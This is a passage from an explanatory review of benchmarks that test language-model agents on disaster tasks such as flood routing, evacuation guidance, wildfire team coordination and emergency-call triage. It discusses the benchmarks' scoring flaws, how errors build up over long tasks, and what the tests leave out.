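Next the agent runs a road-damage tool, keeps the intact roads and joins them into a network. A routing tool then finds the shortest path through it. Each tool produces a new file, and the agent has to pass the right one to the next tool. If it gives the routing tool the map of all roads instead of the intact ones, the tool will still return a route, but the route may run through rubble. Using the wrong earlier result was the most common failure, at 38.5%. In the flood, the same kind of mistake would be planning the truck's journey with yesterday evening's list of open roads.

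DORA counts a number as correct if it is within 20% of the right value, and a point as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the right location. An area is correct if its overlap with the right area is at least half of the area the two cover together. An answer with several parts gets the average of their scores. A route has three parts, which are its start, end and total length.

These rules can give a dangerous route a high score. The correct route in the Noto task is 696 metres long, and any route between 557 and 835 metres passes the length check. An agent that used the map of all roads would get two-thirds of the marks for starting at the kindergarten and ending at the clinic. It would get full marks if its shorter route through the rubble was at least 557 metres long. None of the three parts of the score checks whether the whole route is open, which would matter most to a rescue driver.

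### Where the agents lose marks

The 13 models, most of which now have successors, scored between 24.0% and 53.7%. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored only 18.6% when it answered from the images without tools, so the tools helped.

Wang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the length of the reference trajectory. On tasks with two or three calls, the best models came within 7 percentage points of the reference. On tasks with 11 or more, they were 56 points behind. The gap widened partly because the reference scored higher on longer tasks. Between damage assessment, the type with the fewest calls, and reporting, the type with the most, Gemini's score fell by 9 points while the reference's rose by 22. On short tasks, poor image reading lowers every score, including the reference's, so a good plan adds little. On long tasks, a correct plan adds much more, but the agents mostly fail to produce one.

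To find out why, the researchers gave three of the models the correct order of tools as a hint. The models still had to supply the arguments for each call, such as the file, the damage class and the image resolution. The hint raised their scores by only 1.08 to 4.40 percentage points and left all three 25 to 28 points below the reference. So not knowing which tool comes next accounted for only a small part of the loss. As the Noto example suggests, the most likely explanation is that agents call a sensible tool but give it the wrong data.

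The experiment does not perfectly isolate the arguments, because the models did not always follow the hint. On average, they reproduced only 51% to 63% of the reference sequence before first departing from it, and they might have produced more correct answers if they had followed it fully. Still, the hint raised the share they reproduced by more than 25 points for every model, so the small gain in correct answers is striking.

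Combining different kinds of data was particularly hard for the agents. They scored 52–59% on tasks that used only ordinary aerial or satellite images, but 18–27% when they also had to use map layers such as roads and buildings. This is a serious weakness for disaster work, where finding a dry route to a clinic requires both an image of the flooding and a map of the roads.

Changing the software around the model helped only a little at best. When Google's Gemma-4-31B made a full plan before it started, its score rose by 3.2 points, but each task took more than twice as long. When it used another method and planned without seeing the results of its tool calls, its score fell by 6.9 points. An agent evidently needs to see what a tool returns before deciding how to use it.

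### How small errors build up

In a long task, an agent has many chances to make a small error that ruins the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake spoils the task. Its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance would be about 82%.

Gemini's DORA scores roughly fit a model in which every call has the same independent chance of success. Its score was 76% of the reference's on damage assessment, which takes 3.35 calls on average, and 48% on reporting, which takes 11.96. Under this model, those scores imply a success rate of about 92% per call for damage assessment and 94% for reporting. These estimates are crude because DORA gives partial marks, but they show that scores can be much lower on longer tasks even when the individual steps are no harder.

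Wang and colleagues conclude that having to combine many different tools hurts performance more than task length alone. Tasks about change over time are also long, but they repeat the same few tools for each date, and Gemini got its highest score on them.

The steps of a real task are also not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. But agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, whereas the simple calculation assumes they never recover.

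When errors cluster, the same average error rate leaves more runs free of errors but makes the failed runs worse. At 95% accuracy per step, a 20-step run contains one wrong step on average. If wrong steps always came five at a time, there would be only one cluster for every five runs, so at least 80% of runs would have no errors, compared with 36% if the steps were independent. The remaining runs would go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or disastrous. A supervisor at an emergency desk who checks a handful of runs may therefore see only good ones.

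Agents often have the information to catch the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions that required web research. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model did the annotation. An agent that read the road authority's website first and then ignored the photograph of brown water on the bridge would fit this pattern.

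### DisasterBench and the first point of failure

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the tools in a plan fit together. It comes from the same team as the DisastQA quiz and has 233 tasks and 26 tools. The model reads a request and a description of every tool, then writes a complete plan. For each step, it names the tool, its input and output data, and the earlier step that supplied the input. A program compares the plan with a single answer key, without running it, and passes it only if every field matches.

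The task is hard because many of the tools are alike. For example, there are separate tools for detecting unusual patterns in forests and in cities, and for detecting objects in fog and in low light. A plan can also fail if it connects suitable tools incorrectly, since a flood model may not accept rainfall data in the format that a weather model produces.

DisasterBench tested 14 models with five prompting methods. The highest score was 73.39%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when it compared several candidate plans before choosing one. Gemini was nearly perfect on one-step plans but passed only 53% to 61% of four-step plans, depending on the prompting method. Only three tasks have five or more steps, so DisasterBench gives little evidence about plans as long as DORA's.

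A pass rate does not show what went wrong, and one early mistake can make every later step wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore use a measure called First-Point-of-Failure, which finds where a failed plan first departs from the reference plan and classifies that error. At each step, it checks the tool first, then its inputs and outputs, then its links to earlier steps. If it finds no errors up to the end of the shorter plan, it checks whether the model's plan is too short or too long.

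One chain of tools in DisasterBench goes from rain to traffic. In the invented plan below, the model has chosen all the right tools.

| Step | Answer key | Model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast the rainfall | Forecast the rainfall |
| 2 | Convert the forecast into the flood model's format | Convert the forecast into the flood model's format |
| 3 | Predict flood depth from the converted forecast | Predict flood depth from the original forecast |
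| 4 | Predict traffic speed from the flood depth | Predict traffic speed from the flood depth |

The first point of failure is step 3, where the model gives the flood tool the output of step 1 instead of step 2. This is a parameter-binding error because the model chose the right tool but gave it the wrong data. The traffic prediction in step 4 would also be unreliable, but the measure does not count it as another error because it results from the mistake in step 3. If the model had predicted the flood depth correctly and then stopped, the program would have recorded a structural error.

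Across all models and prompting methods, 8,523 plans failed. The first error was a wrong tool in 48.8% of them, a parameter-binding error in 35.8% and a structural error in 15.4%. Most structural errors were extra steps at the end of the plan.

Chen and colleagues take the first figure, 48.8%, as evidence that models struggle to tell similar tools apart. That is probably part of the explanation, but the figure also includes some missing or additional steps in the middle of plans. If the model had left out the conversion in step 2, for example, the flood tool would have moved up into its place, and the program would have recorded a wrong tool even though the model had not confused the two. The order of the checks similarly affects how the program classifies other errors. Wrong links between steps almost never appear as a separate category because a wrong link usually changes the input, which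 the program checks first.

Some failures had little to do with disasters. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step before writing its plan, its score fell from 57.9% to 36.1%. The researchers then switched on a setting that forces the model to produce valid structured data, and the score rose to 62.2%. The written reasoning had evidently interfered with the format the plan had to follow, so the lower score understated how well the model could plan.

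DisasterBench and DORA seem to point to different main causes of failure, but differences between the tests can explain this. In DisasterBench, the most frequent first error was choosing the wrong tool, whereas in DORA, telling agents which tools to use barely helped. First-Point-of-Failure records only the first error in a plan, so a plan with the wrong tool in step 1 and the wrong data in step 3 counts only as a tool error. DORA's agents also have to find real files and settings as they work, while DisasterBench's models only have to name the data in a plan. Fixing tool choice would therefore still leave other errors, and DORA's results suggest there would be many.

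An emergency desk would also have no answer key for finding an agent's first mistake. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in agent runs without an answer key. The best result was 26.8% for software runs and 32.3% for computer-use runs. A small model they trained for this task did better than all six, so models can learn the skill, but a general-purpose model monitoring a crisis agent could easily miss the first mistake.

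### When a different plan is also right

Scoring an agent against a reference trajectory rewards it for working as the expert did. This is useful when there is only one sensible way to do a task, or when an agent might reach the right answer by luck. But tasks often have more than one good method, and *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) criticises single-reference benchmarks for penalising valid alternatives.

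DisasterBench's rules for connecting tools allow two ways to find vehicles in a foggy photograph. A model may send the picture straight to the detector made for fog, or first to a tool that removes the effects of the weather and then to the detector. Only one of these routes can match the answer key. Experts reviewed the tasks and discarded ambiguous ones, so a task's wording may usually make clear which route the key requires. Still, nobody ran the rejected plans to see whether they would have worked.

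DORA handles this better by using the final answer as the main score and the match with the reference only for diagnosis. This avoids penalizing an agent for an unusual but sound method, but it also gives credit for some lucky answers, such as the route through the rubble.

*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose tasks include finding routes that avoid floodwater, shows how far scores for answers and for tool use can diverge. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the answers right but matched the reference tools only 21% of the time, even when order did not matter. Hasan and colleagues suggest that it often reached correct answers despite invalid tool use. It may equally have used good methods that were not in the reference, and these scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also trained a team of agents built on a small model, using the benchmark's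 own trajectories. The team matched the reference tools 99% of the time and got 90% of the answers right. The better answers are a real gain, but the near-perfect match mostly shows that the agents had learned the methods they were trained on.

An evaluation can give credit for more than one plan. *AgentLens* (2026), which covers software engineering, merges several successful runs of a task into a branching reference, so an agent can follow any known path. This requires several good solutions for every task and may still miss a new one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instead uses a model to judge whether a plan would work, and counts a departure from the reference as an error only if it causes a defect such as a missing prerequisite. On 54 valid plans that differed from the reference, one judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with human annotators 92.6% of the time. For disaster planning, a designer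 could use ordinary code to check what it can, such as whether a route crosses a closed road, and use a model only for the remaining judgments.

### When the right step is to wait

Neither DORA nor DisasterBench gives an agent credit for deciding that it does not know enough to act. Every DORA task comes with a fixed set of data and an expected answer. In DisasterBench, the model writes its whole plan before any tool returns a result. An agent would fail either test if it replied "the photograph of the bridge has no time on it, so I need to ask the road crew," even though that may be the best response in a real flood.

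Waiting is sometimes right even when the danger is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that the bridge is impassable, *L* the harm from sending the truck onto it in that case, and *d* the harm from a ten-minute delay. If ten minutes is enough to get a reliable answer from the crew, waiting is better whenever

p × L > d.

If losing the truck and its driver would be 50 times as bad as the delay, the agent should wait whenever the chance that the bridge is out is above 2%. Given a stale website entry and a photograph of water over the deck, the chance is surely higher. The calculation changes if the crew may not reply, because the wait may then achieve nothing, or if people in the far settlements are already dangerously short of water, because *d* is then larger.

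*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes completing a task from safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands the problem to someone else under conditions the task sets out in advance. A disaster benchmark could use this distinction by including pairs of tasks that look alike, one with enough evidence to act and one without. The agent would have to act in the first and say what was missing in the second, so it could not score well by always acting or always holding back. The test would also have to deduct points for each question the agent asks, since the road crew can answer only so many.

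## Guiding people with partial information in Guide Me Out and CREW-Wildfire

In an evacuation, an agent may have a map of the whole district while the people it directs can see only one street. After it finds a dry route, it still has to send them a message they can use and get them to take the route. DORA and DisasterBench stop at an answer or a plan, so neither tests this.

Several things can restrict those messages. In the flood, the woman can see the water at her door but not the bridge, while the agent has reports about the bridge but cannot see the door. The road crew will answer only a few messages. A siren reaches everyone, but a phone call reaches only one household. Replies can arrive ten minutes late, or not at all if a phone mast loses power. The caller and the agent may not share a language. A test can impose any of these limits without the others, so a claim that agents coped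 with "limited communication" means little unless it specifies which limit.

*Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tests an operator who directs civilians out of a town. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) tests teams of agents that fight forest fires and rescue people. Both restrict what each participant can see, but neither delays or loses messages. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) delays and loses messages, but its agents follow fixed scripts and it uses no language model.

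| Limit | Guide Me Out | CREW-Wildfire | AgentComm-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial view | Civilians see only what is near them | Agents see only the ground near them | Agents learn their destinations only from messages |
| Few or short messages | Up to 250 characters; some broadcasts only every third or fifth turn | No fixed limit | Cuts in channel capacity |
| Recipients | One civilian or all of them | Depends on how the team is organised | A coordinator directs each agent |
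| Delay | None | None | Up to half a second |
| Loss | None | None | Up to 80% of messages |

### One turn of an evacuation

Each map in Guide Me Out shows a town from above, with a network of numbered waypoints along its streets. Some waypoints are exits. Three civilians and twelve threats start at different points. Each turn, the operator, a language model that can also read images, looks at the current map and writes guidance for the civilians. Each civilian is played by another such model, which uses the guidance and its own view, limited by buildings and distance, to pick a neighbouring waypoint. Everyone then moves at once.

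A civilian is saved on reaching an exit, fails on touching a threat, and times out if still on the map after 20 turns. Gonella and colleagues treat failure as the main measure because it represents irreversible harm.

The nine maps have three difficulty levels. Easy maps have three exits, medium maps have one, and hard maps have one exit and a river with only a few bridges. The average distance to an exit rises from about three waypoints to more than six. The researchers chose 50 starting positions for each map and ran each position twice. They checked that every civilian began with at least one open path, so a perfect operator could save everyone if the threats stayed still. In half of the conditions, each threat has a 30% chance of moving to a neighbouring waypoint every turn, which may close the only path.

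The researchers also shuffled the waypoint numbers so that the operator could not use them to guess which waypoints were close together. When neighbouring waypoints had consecutive numbers, one operator model sent civilians along the numerical sequence in 62.7% of turns on one easy map. After the shuffle, this fell to 4.6%.

### One message for everyone or one for each person

A single broadcast can be accurate and still cause harm. In a hypothetical town, 40 people are at each of three places, and there are two ways out. The footbridge can carry 10 people a minute and will flood after 10 minutes. The north road can carry 40 people a minute and stays dry.

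| Group | Minutes to the footbridge | Minutes to the north road |
|---|---|---|
| School | 3 | 9 |
| Church | 3 | 4 |
| Market | 3 | 6 |

The operator broadcasts that the footbridge is the nearest safe exit, which is true for all three groups. All 120 people arrive there at minute 3, and 70 of them cross before it floods. With separate messages, the operator could send only the school to the footbridge and the other two groups to the road. The school would finish crossing at minute 7, the church group would be out by minute 5 and the market group by minute 7.

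The gain comes from planning for the three groups together. One broadcast could have carried the same plan by naming an exit for each place, while an operator who wrote to each group separately but looked only for the shortest way out would still send everyone to the footbridge. In Guide Me Out, the operator sending separate messages deals with one civilian at a time and keeps a separate chat history for each. Gonella and colleagues also describe no limit on how many people can use an exit. Their test therefore measures whether directions written for one person's position get that person out more safely, not whether an operator can spread a crowd over several exits.

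Guide Me Out tested two fairly small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with each playing both the operator and the civilians. On easy maps with stationary threats, short separate messages reduced failures by 30.6 percentage points for Gemma and 28.8 for Qwen, compared with broadcasts. The effect on rescues was less consistent. On hard maps, Qwen's rescue rate was 6.5 points higher with its best broadcast than with short separate messages. The separate messages left 52.4% of civilians still wandering when time ran out.

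With moving threats, the share of civilians saved across all nine maps was as follows.

| Guidance | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, short | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Separate, with a description of threats and exits first | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| Broadcast every turn | 18.4% | 21.3% |
| Broadcast every third turn | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Broadcast every fifth turn | 16.4% | 21.6% |

The three broadcast rows are surprisingly close together, with a message used for five moves working about as well as a new one every turn. By the fifth move, each threat has had four chances to move, and only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the threats will never have left the location in the message. A likely reason the old message still worked is that it also names the exits, which do not move, and that civilians can see the nearest threats themselves.

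The comparison between separate messages and broadcasts changes the operator's information and the number of messages as well as the number of recipients, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The operator who writes separate messages knows where each civilian is and names the next waypoint, sending three messages a turn. The broadcasting operator sends one message and cannot see the civilians, so it can only describe the danger zones and recommend an exit, and each civilian must work out a route from a partial view. Adding a broadcasting operator who can see the civilians would be useful, because real emergency desk staff often know roughly where people are even when they can send only one alert.

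Results from a stronger model suggest that part of the difference comes from the civilians' route-finding, since civilians who are better at turning a general warning into a route need fewer personal directions. Gonella and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 as both operator and civilians on one easy and one hard map with stationary threats. On the easy map, it saved 79.0% of civilians with short separate messages and 75.3% with a broadcast every third turn, a gap of 3.7 points. Gemma's gap, averaged over the easy maps, was 32.5 points. Separate messages were still safer for GPT-5.4, with 2.7% of civilians failing on the easy map against 10.7% for the broadcast, and 2.3% against 16.7% on the hard one. The runs on these two maps cost about $400, and the researchers estimated that the full set of conditions would have cost $10,800, so they did not test GPT-5.4 with moving threats.

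### More information did not always help

The researchers also varied whether the operator received the map as a picture, a written list of every waypoint and its neighbours, or both. The list contains all the connections needed to plan a route, but both models did better with the picture. With short separate messages, the share of civilians Gemma saved was 26.1 percentage points higher with the picture than with the list.

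Giving the operator the list as well as the picture lowered Gemma's rescues by 27.7 points, and nearly all the lost rescues became timeouts. With Qwen, it reduced timeouts by 28.9 points but raised failures by 31.1. Having both clearly helped only when Qwen wrote the longer separate messages. DORA's agents also struggled to combine images with map layers, so an emergency desk should not assume that a second accurate source will improve an agent's advice.

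Longer messages had mixed effects too. Asking the operator to describe the threats and exits before giving an order reduced failures for both small models on hard maps, but left more civilians wandering. For GPT-5.4 it was the best method, saving 65.6% of civilians on the hard map compared with 57.7% for short orders. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), which tested agents sharing facts in artificial tasks, similarly found that models can fail to use a message even when it contains all the information the task requires.

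Many of the timeouts happened because the operator kept sending a civilian back and forth between waypoints. Gonella and colleagues call a timeout an acceptable fallback because the civilian is unharmed when the test ends, but their results show that timing out is less safe when threats move. Gemma's failure rate on easy maps rose from 15.7% to 45.6% when the threats began to move, and on hard maps most of the additional failures with short separate messages came from civilians who would otherwise have timed out. In a flood, someone still walking back and forth after 20 turns would be in growing danger.

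### Good directions or obedient civilians

A high score in Guide Me Out requires the operator to give good directions and the civilians to follow them, but the design makes following them easy. The civilians are instructed to use the operator's message to choose their next move, and their instructions include examples in which a civilian ordered to a waypoint goes there. When civilians receive separate messages, they have little left to decide.

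The researchers paired different models with each other to check whether the models did well only because they were talking to copies of themselves. These are the shares of people saved with separate short messages on one easy map with moving threats.

| Operator | Gemma civilians | Qwen civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen | 34.7% | 35.0% |

Changing the operator changed the score by 11 to 13 points, compared with at most 2 for changing the civilians. So the score mainly reflects how well the operator plans a route for someone who will follow it. Gonella and colleagues set out to measure this, and they warn against using the results to predict how real people would respond.

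The design leaves out persuasion. Sometimes the right order is to walk away from an exit to get around a threat. A simulated civilian will probably accept this, but a father who is carrying a child and can see the exit may want a convincing reason, and the test cannot show whether the operator's reason is good enough. Experiments with people could help. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), a language model acts as a coordinator and gives the operator of a simulated rescue either a one-sentence instruction or a briefing of three or four sentences.

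Also, only the civilians lack information. The operator has a complete and current map, and the civilians cannot reply. In the flood, by contrast, the caller knows things the agent does not, such as how fast the water is rising and whether both children can walk. Gonella and colleagues left out replies to score the guidance separately from the operator's skill at clearing up misunderstandings. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it means that operators are not penalized for failing to ask questions.

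### Teams in a spreading fire

The agents in CREW-Wildfire are firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters, and none of them starts with a view of the whole map. The software gives each one a short written summary of its surroundings, and the rest of the map stays hidden until an agent gets close. Drones can find fires but can't put them out, and the firefighters who can may need a helicopter to get there. The team does well only if the other agents learn what a drone has found in time to act.

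The software generates a new landscape for each scenario and spreads the fire from cell to cell according to slope, moisture and wind. The wind factor is cos θ + 1, where θ is the angle between the wind and the direction of spread, so it is 2 straight downwind, 1 across the wind and 0 straight upwind. A fire can therefore cross a firebreak that looked sufficient when the team planned it.

Hyun and colleagues tested four published methods of organising a team of agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now long out of date. Some methods had a leader, and others let every agent plan for itself. They did 410 runs across 12 kinds of task, several of them in two sizes. The software can handle more than 2,000 agents, but the largest team they tested had 15, partly because longer and more frequent messages made bigger teams expensive.

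The fire-control scores are negative because a team loses one point for every tree destroyed and 20 for every agent lost. In the task that combines all the goals, a team also loses 100 points for every civilian lost. The table gives the average score of the best team on each task.

| Task | Perfect score | Best team | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut marked trees with 10 firefighters | 75 | 72 | 0 |
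| Move 12 firefighters by helicopter | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Rescue 9 civilians from a known place | 9 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Find a fire on a large map | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and rescue 5 civilians | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Put out a fire at a known place | 0 | −593 | −520 |
| Find a fire and suppress it | 0 | −1,063 | −1,063 |
| All goals together | 0 | −5,516 | −5,503 |

The teams could divide up simple work, but none rescued any civilian whose location it did not already know. When the teams knew where the fire was, all four did worse than a team that stayed still, because they lost agents in the flames. If the fire burned the same number of trees either way, the best team's extra penalty of 73 points is equivalent to losing three or four of its eight firefighters. When the teams had to find the fire and suppress it, all four got the same average score as a team that did nothing, which suggests that they had no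 effect on the fire.

A score of −593 would be impossible to interpret without the comparison with doing nothing. Such simple comparisons remain useful for newer models. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to predict how many people would be working on a fire the next day. None did better than a rule that repeats today's number.

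The most common failures were in coordination. Leaders sent several agents to cut the same tree. In teams without a leader, agents exchanged vague messages in which each tried to take charge of the whole plan. When the fire crossed a boundary, most agents kept to the agreed plan and often died as a result.

Hyun and colleagues intended the combined task to test whether a team could prioritize between rescuing civilians and fighting the fire, but no team reached a situation with both an advancing fire and civilians in danger. The scoring rule would also have been a questionable measure of those priorities. It counts one civilian as equal to 100 trees, so a plan that saved 101 trees but let a civilian die would score higher than one that saved the civilian instead.

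### Newer models and better organisation

*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) uses this simulator again with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two of its three authors also built the original benchmark. The paper extends the benchmark to 25 missions with up to 50 agents, and in some missions a drone drops out or a helicopter fails on the way.

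Their method, ORCH, gives each team a hierarchy suited to its mission. One kind of manager divides up work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different areas. Another kind puts dependent steps in order, such as finding the fire before deploying firefighters. Workers send short reports upwards, and managers pass revised orders down. In the largest mission, one manager takes 50 agents through scouting, monitoring, positioning and suppression, while five other managers each run a group.

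Teams using the four older methods succeeded in 6.9% to 13.5% of runs, even with the newer models. ORCH succeeded in 53.1% when a human expert designed the hierarchy and in 42.2% when one language model designed it and another checked it. The missions differ from those of 2025, so these figures do not measure progress since then. But the low scores for the older methods show that better models alone did not solve the coordination problem. Within ORCH, the mid-sized Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 did better overall than GPT-5.4.

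Clearer assignments seem to have helped more than better communication. Ji and colleagues report that 51% to 65% of the older teams' runs failed because individual workers didn't carry out their tasks, compared with 13% to 21% of ORCH's. Communication breakdowns caused at most 7.1% of runs to fail under any method. A language model classified these causes and nobody independently checked its labels, so the exact split between causes is uncertain.

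A mission that ends is also easier to handle than a real disaster. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, studied language models that direct robots while hazards spread and evacuees keep moving. They found that a model's record of past events grows without limit, its reasoning gets worse as the number of robots and targets increases, and the model stops actively monitoring once it has covered the search area. In the flood, an agent that stopped monitoring would check the bridge in the morning and still rely on that result at noon. To keep the record from growing, they replace it with a new summary of the current situation each time the model has to make a decision.

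### When the radio fails or people panic

AgentComm-Bench shows that a team that depends entirely on instructions can do very badly when messages are lost. A coordinator tells four agents where to go on a small grid, and they reach 96.7% of their destinations when every message arrives but only 10.0% when 80% of messages are lost. Sending each message twice lowers the chance of losing both copies to 64% (0.8²), and the agents then reach 21.9%. In another task, the agents search for hidden targets and can find some without instructions. They find 26.8% of the targets with perfect communication and 20.7% with none, a difference of only 6.1 percentage points.

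Separate messages in Guide Me Out may have the same weakness. A civilian told to go to waypoint 23 has nothing to follow after getting there if the next order does not arrive. A broadcast that names an exit remains useful for longer. Civilians did about as well with a broadcast every fifth turn as with one every turn, although these gaps are regular and the first message always arrives, which makes this easier than a failing radio. Separate messages did best with perfect communication, but they could also suffer most without it. An operator could guard against this by adding the exit and the rest of the route to each order.

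Some evidence from teams of language models suggests that central control is more fragile. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) had them defend a perimeter against intruders in a game, with bursts of lost messages, false reports or limited radio range. These disruptions raised the share of intruders who got through by 10 to 18 percentage points when one commander gave the orders, but by at most 5 points when the defenders divided the tasks among themselves. If the commander's messages stop, defenders who can see an intruder still have information to act on, but a civilian behind a building may not.

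Neither evacuation by message nor rescue from a wildfire has been made to include panic in these tests.

The civilians in Guide Me Out differ only in where they stand and what they can see, and in CREW-Wildfire firefighters pick civilians up. Real people may freeze, follow a neighbour or go back for a relative. A designer could add civilians who do these things at a known rate, drop some messages and let the civilians reply. The operator would then have to find out whether someone who had not moved never received the order and needs to hear it again, or ignored it and may need a better reason.

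## Emergency calls with simulated callers and dispatch priorities

Almost everything on an emergency call depends on the caller's answers, whereas the civilians in Guide Me Out cannot reply. The call-taker has to calm the caller enough to get those answers, work out what has happened, and assign a priority that decides how soon an ambulance or police patrol arrives. When vehicles are scarce, a high priority for one caller means a longer wait for another. According to the research review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, unclear or missing information can lead to over-triage or under-triage. Over-triage sends more help than a person needs, while under-triage sends too little or sends it too late.

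Emergency lines have started to use AI, mostly for simpler work. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of US 911 emergency centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to begin with routine tasks, including transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

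### A simulated caller and a simulated dispatcher

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole ambulance calls, with one language-model agent as the caller and another as the dispatcher. Each case starts from a patient in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. A language model turns the record into a short story with a setting, a time of day and visible symptoms, since a real caller would not recite a medical chart. It also decides who is calling. This can be the patient, a bystander, a relative or friend, several people at once, someone who may have caused the emergency, or someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language. It must rule out impossible choices, such as an unconscious patient. Five transcripts of real 911 calls give the caller agent examples of how frightened people talk.

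The dispatcher agent has the same five transcripts and a library of protocols. The library draws on a US national curriculum for dispatchers and covers 32 chief complaints (the main problems that calls are about). At each turn, a classifier reads the conversation so far and either picks one of the 32 or records that it lacks information. If it picks one, the software adds the matching protocol to the dispatcher's instructions, including what to ask and what first aid to recommend. The dispatcher can also contact the police, the fire service or a reference system for dispatch priorities, although language models simulated their replies in this study.

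Four physicians with emergency training rated 100 simulated calls, including 20 that all four rated. They answered seven questions about each call.

| Question about the dispatcher | Result |
|---|---|
| Did it give advice? | Yes in 91% of calls |
| Was the amount of advice adequate? | Mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Was the advice helpful? | Mostly 4 or 5 |
| Was the number of questions reasonable? | Only 3 in 37% of calls |
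| Were the questions relevant? | Mostly 4 or 5 |
| Did it contact the right other services? | Yes in 94% |
| Did it say to call back if necessary? | Yes in 97% |

The physicians agreed fairly well on the 20 shared calls, with agreement above 0.70 on every question, where 1 is perfect agreement. Separate software classified 90.4% of the dispatcher's output as emotionally neutral and none of it as impolite, and rated the wording as readable by a 12-year-old. The caller sounded suitably distressed, with fear in 31% of its output and sadness in 25%.

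These results are good, but they are hard to judge because Li and colleagues did not have the physicians rate human dispatchers for comparison. The physicians also did not rate a version of the agent without the protocols, so the study cannot show how much the protocols helped. No working dispatchers served as raters. The simulated caller may also have been too easy to understand, because it drew on the same library of medical facts as the dispatcher and could have described symptoms in the terms used in the protocols.

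*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents outside emergencies, separates the caller from the agent more strictly. Its simulated caller gets a list of facts it knows and a list of facts it does not know, but never sees the actions expected of the agent. It answers one question at a time, even if the agent asks three. As with any simulated user, the choice of caller model still affects the results, so a fair comparison needs the same one for every agent.

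### A warm call with the wrong priority

None of the seven questions covered whether the dispatcher assigned the right priority. An invented call from the morning of the flood shows why this omission matters.

A man calls because his 70-year-old father has fallen on the stairs while carrying boxes up from the wet ground floor. The agent takes the address and reads it back. It tells the son that he did the right thing by calling, and asks whether his father is awake, bleeding and able to move his legs. It advises the son not to lift his father, to keep him warm and to call back if anything changes. Then it requests an ambulance for a fall without serious injury. The only free ambulance goes to someone with a broken leg, and the father is next in the queue.

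The agent never asked why the man fell. He had felt pressure in his chest and fainted, so he may have been having a heart attack and should have been first in the dispatch order.

This call would get a yes on all three yes-or-no questions, and probably high marks for the advice. A careful physician might mark down the relevance of the agent's questions. But the physicians in the DispatchMAS study saw only the conversation, and this one contains no sign of a heart problem. To catch the error, a rater would need to see the patient's record, the source of the caller agent's story.

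Li and colleagues list "premature misclassification" among their system's failures, along with asking too many questions. Their classifier can change its answer at every turn, which should help. However, the dispatcher's questions come from the protocol for the current complaint, so questions from the protocol for falls may never bring out the fact that would change the classification. A designer could use the hospital record to set the correct priority for each case in advance, then count over-triage and under-triage separately.

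Evaluations need to count missed emergencies and unnecessary dispatches separately, because a crude rule can look good on one of them. *DispatchRAG* (2026) tested systems that use videos of traffic accidents to decide what to send. Of its 500 cases, 320 needed an ambulance. A system that always sent one would be right 64% of the time and would never miss an injured person, but it would make 180 unnecessary ambulance trips. In the same study, a system that looked up real dispatch protocols made the best choices about which units to send, while a leading general-purpose model wrote richer messages for crews and civilians.

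Under-triage can also be most common among the people in most danger. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on written questions from respiratory patients. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of high-risk ones, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%. The high-risk rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 cases, but a dispatch test should still report high-risk calls separately, since an overall rate can hide more frequent under-triage among them.

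Even a very limited tool may have to make this kind of decision. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes an AI system in New Orleans that answers 911 calls only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The system can give an update to callers reporting the same crash, and it transfers all other calls to a person. The difficult case is a caller who is reporting the same crash but has just noticed that a passenger has stopped breathing. A test would need to include such callers and count how many reach a person.

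### Changing one detail about a person

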